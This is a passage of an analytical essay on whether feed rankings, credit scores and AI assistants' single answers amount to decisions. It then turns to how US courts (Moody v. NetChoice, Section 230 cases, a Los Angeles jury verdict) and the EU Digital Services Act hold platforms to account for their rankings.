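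### Does a feed pass judgement on the viewer?

Farrell and Fourcade regard credit scoring and feeds as versions of one technology that classifies people and then allocates things to them. They would say that Ruth's app passes judgement on her, even though it only plays her another video, just as the lender's software does when it classes an applicant as too risky. Netflix, for instance, places each subscriber in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and that placement changes as the subscriber watches.

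This argument builds on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that people react to the categories others put them in. Someone who knows that an official has classed her as unfit for work can accept the label, dispute it or campaign to change its definition. A viewer can't do any of this with a category she has never heard of, which may not correspond to anything with a name. The system treats her next click as a response and reclassifies her.

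So a feed does classify its viewers, but classifying people does not always mean condemning them. Nobody thinks less of Ruth because a server has grouped her with people who like shipwrecks. It would matter more if the same inference kept her from seeing job vacancies or led the feed to show her expensive loans when she was short of money. What the system withheld or promoted could then harm her without anyone having condemned her. A loan refusal doesn't condemn anyone either. Condemnation therefore distinguishes a criminal conviction from both lending and feeds much better than it distinguishes lending from feeds.

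### The case for one kind of power

None of these features cleanly separates rankings from decisions, as someone who denies the distinction would expect. On this view, a decision is just the extreme case of influence, in which compliance is certain.

To make the argument precise, let d be the difference a system makes to someone's chance of an outcome:

d = P(outcome if the system favours her) − P(outcome if it doesn't)

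When software alone approves or refuses a loan, its output changes the applicant's chance of getting the loan by 100 percentage points. Recruiters interviewed 12% of applicants moved to fifth place in a ranking and 1% of those left at fiftieth, a difference of 11 points. Another ranking raised support for an opinion from 40% to 40.1%, a difference of 0.1 points. These effects lie on one scale, and there is no obvious point between 0.1 and 100 where influence becomes a different kind of power.

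On this scale, refusals are also less final than they seem. If a refused applicant has an 80% chance of a loan elsewhere, one lender's refusal lowers her chance of getting credit by only 0.2, which is close to the effect of the recruiters' list. A ranking with a small d can still change many outcomes if enough people see it. With a d of 0.001, a ranking seen by 100 million people changes 100,000 outcomes, as many as a lender that settles 100,000 applications by software.

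Both kinds of system also rely on inferences about people's past behaviour and apply values that the operator chose. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar discusses loans, visas, bail, job advertisements, search results and feeds under a single concept of power, and sets the same three tests for all of them. It may not matter much to a person who can't find work whether a system rejected their application or never showed them the job advertisement.

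This is a powerful argument, but what makes something a decision is that it settles a matter without leaving it to anyone else's judgement, not that compliance is certain. Suppose a lender's software approves half of its borderline applicants at random. A favourable score then raises an applicant's probability of approval by less than 1, yet the software still decides every case. Or suppose a woman always follows her sister's advice about money. The advice almost entirely determines what she does, but the sister has only influenced her, because the woman can still ask for her sister's reasons, judge otherwise and stop following the advice.

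Those who think shaping exposure and deciding differ only in degree can reply that the person left to decide may do so only on paper. A woman who follows her sister's advice without thinking about it has in effect handed over the decision, and in the SCHUFA ruling the court took much the same view of lenders that follow a score. This is a fair point, and it means that whether a system advises or decides depends on what people actually do with its output. The distinction still holds, but some systems sold as advice are on this test making decisions.

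Deciding and shaping exposure are best understood as different uses of the same kind of power. Lazar's tests therefore apply to both, and they should be stricter where the effects are larger or the operator governs other people's dealings. But because the uses differ, some of the claims people can make depend on whether a system has decided their case. Someone who is refused can ask for the reasons and for a hearing before a person who can reverse the refusal. Most orderings of a feed don't decide anyone's case, so people have to ask for a justification of the ranking rule instead.

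### Six systems compared

The features vary separately, as a comparison of six familiar systems shows.

| System | Can the operator avoid ordering people or items? | Who feels the effect? | Is there an event to contest? | Does it judge a person? | Whose dealings does it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Yes, staff can judge each case | One applicant, heavily | Yes, the refusal | Yes, her risk | The lender's own |
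| Credit score | Yes | One borrower, at many lenders | Partly, when a lender uses it | Yes, her risk | Those of borrowers and lenders |
| Candidate shortlist | Not if too many people apply | Applicants whom nobody reads about | Yes, if they find out | Yes, her suitability | The employer's own |
| Job-advertisement delivery | No, each space goes to some advertisement | Groups that rarely see certain jobs | Rarely | Yes, by guessing her interests | Those of employers and workers |
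| A shop's search results | No | Sellers heavily, buyers slightly | Mostly changes to the rule | Mainly goods, sometimes sellers | Its own, and other sellers' if it hosts them |
| Entertainment feed | No | Many viewers slightly, some creators heavily | Mostly changes to the rule | Yes, by guessing her tastes | Those of creators and viewers |

Only the loan refusal has every feature of a classic decision. The credit score rates a person but doesn't determine an outcome by itself. The shortlist is a ranking, but it also determines the outcome for every candidate the recruiter never reaches. Regulators who wanted to cover decisions but not rankings would have to classify the shortlist as one or the other, and either classification would leave something out.

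The shop is the most awkward case. A shop that sells only its own stock can arrange its shelves as it likes, within consumer law, but Amazon also ranks the goods of independent sellers who compete with it. Farrell and Fourcade cite the legal scholar Lina Khan's argument that Amazon uses its sales data and its control of search results to strengthen its dominance. A seller on page nine of the results has lost business because of a rule written by a competitor. That gives her a better complaint about authority than most loan applicants have, even though no software has refused her anything.

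### An assistant that gives one answer

AI assistants increasingly answer questions directly, where a search engine would return a list of sources. Lazar expects them to gain more power over what people know than search engines have, because they choose the sources and also summarise and explain them.

Suppose a man asks for a plumber, and two local firms have almost the same score. On a results page, the second firm would still get some attention, but it gets none from an assistant that always names the higher-scoring firm. For the plumbers, the single answer works like a threshold set at the top score. The assistant could alternate between the two firms, as the job site could with Anna and Beth, but it could not do this with a question about the safe dose of a medicine, where the second-best answer may be wrong.

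When a man asks an assistant for a plumber and gets a single answer, the assistant is still shaping his exposure, because he can ask again or look elsewhere. But unlike a list, a single answer gives him no alternatives to compare, so he may take it for a fact about plumbers when it is partly a choice by the assistant's designers. If the assistant refuses to answer, it does decide something, because it withholds an option he can't restore by scrolling down. Lazar argues that companies that train models to refuse certain requests are governing the users as much as the models.

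In *Communicative Justice*, Lazar also imagines a more hopeful possibility, an assistant that asks people what they want to see, searches on their behalf, explains its choices and reminds them when they drift from their own plans. It wouldn't need to infer their wishes from months of clicks, and it might run on their own phones. Ruth could tell it in the morning that she wanted no more than ten minutes of shipwrecks. Lazar admits that the companies most likely to build these assistants own the platforms the assistants would replace.

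An assistant may also book the plumber without asking, making the choice that a list would have left to the customer. He authorised this and can change the assistant's instructions, but he may never find out that the other firm was free that afternoon and charged half as much.

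## Who can be held to account for a ranking?

Notice, reasons, appeal and human review all start from an individual case, but most feed rankings don't give viewers or authors a case that anyone could reopen.

Florida and Texas tried to extend some of these remedies to social media anyway. Laws both states passed in 2021 required large platforms to give an individual explanation to users whose posts they removed or altered. A federal appeals court thought platforms could manage the Texas requirement because they already handled complaints and appeals and would only have to handle more. That may be right for removals, but individual explanations wouldn't work for ranking. The average Facebook user missed about 1,200 posts a day in 2015. Facebook would have had to send that many notices a day for that user alone, and nearly all would have given the same reason, that other posts had scored higher.

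Courts and regulators have therefore mostly shifted their attention from individual rankings to the systems that produce them. In the United States, they must first address the companies' claim that the output of these systems is speech.

### Ranking as expression

The Texas law would have made large platforms carry and promote posts they wanted to remove or play down. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected that this would force platforms to change their own message, which is their selection of other people's posts.

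In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) agreed in the case of Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage. It relied on earlier rulings about compiling other people's speech. In 1974 it had struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that attacked them. In 1995 it had let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay and lesbian group, although they admitted nearly everyone else. It had ruled, by contrast, that law schools had to let military recruiters onto campus, because a school expresses nothing by hosting job interviews. The majority thought a curated feed was more like the newspaper and the parade than the job interviews.

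The comparison is fair where a platform demotes posts because of what it thinks of them. A government that could order a platform to make its feed more balanced would also decide what counts as balance. The Court held that a state may not override a private speaker's selection just to improve public debate, though it may use other measures, such as competition law. In the United States, that holding would probably rule out some of what Lazar wants democratic governments to do about the distribution of attention.

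In *Moody*, the Court didn't decide whether either state's law was valid. It sent both cases back because nobody had worked out how the laws would apply to services such as direct messaging, Gmail or Uber. It also left the lower courts to decide whether the duty to explain unduly burdens expression, since the duty is unconstitutional only if it does.

### Feeds that only follow the user

The majority added in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without regard to independent standards about content. In a separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of people at a platform who decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and write an algorithm to find them. The Constitution protects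 that choice even if software does most of the deleting. Barrett thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

She also asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to decide which posts those are. X comes close to her example, since it uses Grok to predict whether posts might break its rules. Her question resembles the argument for a responsibility gap, except that here the company would lose a right because no person chose the output. The answers to the questions of blame and expression can differ, because executives can deserve blame for what a tool does without expressing anything through each post it removes.

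Fourteen states sued TikTok in October 2024, and at least ten have defeated its attempts to have their cases dismissed, according to *TikTok After Moody*, a student note by Zhao published at Harvard Law School. Some of the judges relied on the footnote, and others held that features such as endless scrolling do harm whatever the videos contain. Zhao proposes asking whether a system ranks videos partly by what is in them, such as their subject or length, or only by how people have reacted to them. Illinois alleges that TikTok uses only reactions. If so, Zhao argues, the feed conveys nobody's view of the videos.

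The legal scholar Jack Balkin objects that algorithms maximise engagement because people programmed them to, so the result still serves human goals. He is right that people make these choices, and X's decision to count a copied link 40 times as much as a like was a human judgement. But so is a lender's cut-off, and nobody treats a loan refusal as a statement of opinion about risk. A company can be held to account for a choice even if the choice doesn't express anything.

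Zhao's test has practical weaknesses, though. Few feeds would meet it, because platforms usually mix engagement with some standards of their own, as X does when it stops recommending posts with certain safety labels. A company could also add a few content preferences to its formula to claim protection. It is also hard to establish what a secret formula contains. Illinois describes TikTok's feed as responding only to behaviour, but in an earlier case TikTok conceded that its feed, as the complaint described it, did not respond only to behaviour.

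In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, took the states' side of this argument in a case about a Californian law on children's feeds. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* quotes his description of the feeds run by Meta, TikTok and YouTube as "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". That description is inaccurate if those feeds work like X's, because Epstein and colleagues found that the values X's ranking promoted tended to conflict with those its users said they held. But a ranking can misrepresent users' interests without conveying a message, so the judge's conclusion may hold even if his description is wrong. The companies have appealed.

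### If it is speech, can people sue over it?

Companies that call their feeds their own speech risk losing protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That law, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, but it doesn't cover the service's own speech.

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's For You feed recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, reversed most of that decision. Judge Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, relied on *Moody* to reason that a curated feed is the platform's own expression, that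 recommending this video to Nylah was therefore TikTok's expression too, and that Section 230 does not protect a company's own expression. The court limited its ruling to recommendations. If Nylah had searched for the video, TikTok might have been seen as more like a host of other people's material.

The ruling let the case continue and did not find TikTok liable. Its reasoning is hasty, though it has some appeal because a company that claims a publisher's rights should not escape a publisher's responsibilities. A newspaper editor who prints a reader's letter exercises her own judgement, but the reader still wrote the letter. Choosing what to print is much of what a publisher does, and Section 230 protects online services from being treated as publishers of other people's words. Congress passed it after a New York court held a message-board company responsible for a user's defamatory posts,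 partly because the company screened what people wrote. If selecting material were enough to lose protection, the law would not protect companies in the kind of case that prompted it.

Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with the result in part, suggested a more convincing distinction. He would shield TikTok from liability for hosting the video, but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful. According to the complaint, TikTok knew that other children had died. Tying liability to what the company knew is closer to ordinary ideas of blame than asking whether a ranking counts as speech.

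Other appeals courts have not followed the Third Circuit. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the child of a victim of the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's recommendations had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim’s Child* (2025) quotes Judge Barbara Keenan's reason, which was that the claim attacked the way Facebook "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content". Judge Allison Rushing dissented in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Even without Section 230, M.P. would have had to prove that this particular man would not have acted as he did without the feed.

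The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the same result in April 2026. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Nelson and Berzon (2026) upheld the dismissal of a case brought by Rohingya people from Myanmar, who alleged that Facebook's design had encouraged posts that incited violence against them. But both judges wrote separately to criticise the precedents that bound them. Marsha Berzon would not have extended the protection to recommending content or connecting users, and Ryan Nelson thought courts had read far more into Section 230 than its words support. They were two of the panel's three judges, so the law in the Ninth Circuit looks less secure than the result suggests. Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June.

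The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, and TikTok dropped its appeal in *Anderson*. For now, whether a family can sue over a recommendation depends a good deal on where it files.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawyers for young users have avoided much of this dispute by suing over how companies design their products. In the first such case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Her claim covered features including endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

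Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported that the jury found against Meta and YouTube on 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that YouTube knew or should have known of the danger to minors, that it failed to warn users adequately, and that this failure contributed to the harm. The jurors could reach these findings if a reasonable company would have seen the danger, without proof that an engineer meant to hurt her or knew which videos the software would choose.

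The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that the jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. This brought the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube. The jurors split ten to two on the negligence questions, which is enough in a California civil case.

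Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June. She held that Section 230 does not address design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors to disregard content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Both companies said they would appeal.

That instruction may help the verdict survive an appeal, but it limits what the verdict can show about ranking. Jurors can judge automatic playback without considering what it plays, but judging recommendations without considering content is much harder, since recommending means choosing content. The verdict also covers the design as a whole, so nobody can tell whether the jury would have found the ranking negligent on its own.

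The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers estimate what similar claims are worth. More than 3,300 similar claims were pending in California's courts. At $6 million each, they would cost the companies nearly $20 billion, though many may be weaker than hers. So far the companies have mostly settled. The first school district chosen for trial settled for $27 million, and on 26 August Meta settled with nearly every state. That deal is worth up to $18 billion over ten years, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*, but $5 billion of it depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreeing to similar deals. Meta also agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Snap settled with two teenagers who had already settled with the other companies, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during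 trial*.

Settlements compensate people and can change a product, but a company that settles doesn't have to explain its ranking. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear early appeals by Meta and TikTok in the parallel federal litigation. It held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and gives no right to avoid being sued (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). A company may therefore have to hand over documents and send executives to testify even in a case it eventually wins. Patients in the nH Predict case got their first answers in much the same way.

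### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small businesses, to explain their recommender systems whether or not an injured user sues. Their terms and conditions must set out the main parameters in plain language, including the most significant criteria and why some count more than others. They must also describe any options users have to change these parameters.

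The article doesn't expressly require platforms to disclose the weights. A platform might try to comply by explaining that it considers what people watch, like and share, and that replies count for more than likes. Its users would then be in a similar position to readers of X's 2025 code, which left out the weights. Since hardly anyone reads terms and conditions, the disclosure is likely to be more useful to journalists and researchers than to viewers.

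Article 38 also requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated inferences about a person from data about them. That version could show the newest posts, or the videos most popular in the viewer's country. Platforms only have to offer the option, so they can leave the personalised feed as the default.

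Articles 34 and 35 impose the most demanding duties. At least once a year, these large services must assess the serious risks that their design creates, including risks to elections, freedom of expression, children and mental well-being. They must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce these risks, which can include changing the ranking. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

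Risk assessment works better than a lawsuit for small effects on many people, because nobody has to show whose opinion or mood the feed changed. It also makes the companies that hold the data do the research. But a company can write a long report about risks and change very little, so much depends on how closely the Commission reads it.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. In February 2026 it announced preliminary findings that the app's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations. According to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană* ("European Commission"), the Commission said TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to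 dismiss. It suggested phasing out endless scrolling, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports.

Preliminary findings are more like a charge than a verdict. The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before deciding whether there was a breach.

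News reports sometimes present preliminary findings as established violations. In July 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings, about the protection of minors, and ChinaTechNews reported them under the headline *EU Finds TikTok Violated Digital Rules By Failing to Protect Minors' Privacy* (2026).

The step that bears most directly on ranking came on 6 November, when the European Commission objected to "rabbit holes" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm vulnerable adults and children when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The preliminary findings cover both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its attempts to reduce it. Users can press a button marked "not interested", but the feed goes on favouring topics they watched before,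 according to *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor* ("TikTok in the European Commission's sights for harming users' mental health"). For example, if a girl has watched 20 dieting videos to the end and then rejects two, a system that learns from her behaviour could still favour dieting because it has ten times as many signals for it as against it.

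A similar complaint would be difficult to bring in most American courts. The Commission objects to the effects of a feed that repeats a certain kind of content, whereas the Los Angeles jurors had to disregard content. Outside the Third Circuit, Section 230 would probably block a claim that described the harm as the Commission does. American law is therefore most useful against features like automatic playback, which would keep people watching whatever it played, and least useful against the ranking itself.

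None of the TikTok findings is final. On 30 November the European Commission (2026) still described the latest one as preliminary, and it had not fined TikTok under the Act. TikTok may never be fined, since it avoided a fine over advertising transparency in 2025 by changing its app. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act to X in December 2025, for its paid verification badges, advertisement archive and restrictions on researchers, not for how it ranks posts.

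### Changing the default

In September 2026, Australia's government was moving ahead with a plan to show people a chronological feed unless they opted in to an algorithmic one. The plan would leave the ranking formula unchanged. Hutchinson thinks other countries may treat the plan as a trial.

The default could matter more than whether people can change it. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, roughly a quarter of X users had switched to the chronological feed. If the same share of people changed whatever setting they were given, about 75% would end up with the algorithm under a rule like the EU's and 25% under a rule like Australia's. The real gap might be smaller, because a platform that earns more from its ranked feed has an incentive to keep inviting people to switch to it.

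The evidence for chronological feeds is mixed. In the 2020 election experiments, users who were given them spent less time on the platform but saw more untrustworthy posts. An opt-in rule would still improve on the present form of consent, because someone who asks for the ranked feed has agreed to it in a way that Ruth, who accepted a page of terms, has not. But the rule would also let the company answer later complaints by saying that the user chose the ranked feed.

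California and New York have changed the default only for children. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from showing personalised feeds to minors without a parent's verifiable consent, and restricts notifications at night and during school hours. New York passed a similar law on feeds in 2024. Judge Davila declined to block SB 976 in August 2026 and has since refused to suspend enforcement while the companies appeal.

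Compliance with these laws is simple to check, because a platform either has the parent's consent or doesn't. But once a parent agrees, the laws' feed restrictions don't limit what the ranking shows the child. Parents also have little information when deciding whether to agree, because they can't see what the feed would show.

### Answerable to whom?

The tools differ in who has to answer, who can demand the answer, and what it covers.

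| Tool | Who answers | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and appeal | The platform | The author of a restricted post | One restriction |
| Negligence lawsuit | The company | An injured user and a jury | Harm from a design whose danger it should have foreseen |
| Disclosure of main parameters | The company | Anyone who reads the terms | The ranking rule, in outline |
| Risk assessment | The company | Auditors and the European Commission | Whether it looked for harm across its users and reduced it |
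| Feed without profiling, or chronological default | The company | Regulators | Offering the choice, but not the results of either feed |
| Parental consent | The company | The state's attorney general | Showing a child a personalised feed without permission |

Viewers who suffer serious harm have the best recourse, if the law lets them sue and they can show that the design contributed to the harm. The Commission can act for viewers whose losses are too small or too uncertain to prove. Neither group can make a platform explain a particular evening's feed, though for most evenings this matters little.

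People whose work is ranked have much less recourse. An author who loses most of her readers because the ranking weights changed has no decision to appeal, and a jury is unlikely to recognise her loss as an injury. In Europe she can read which signals matter most, and the Commission could ask whether the change threatened freedom of expression across the platform. But the company does not have to tell her how the change affected authors like her, even if it measured the effect before release.
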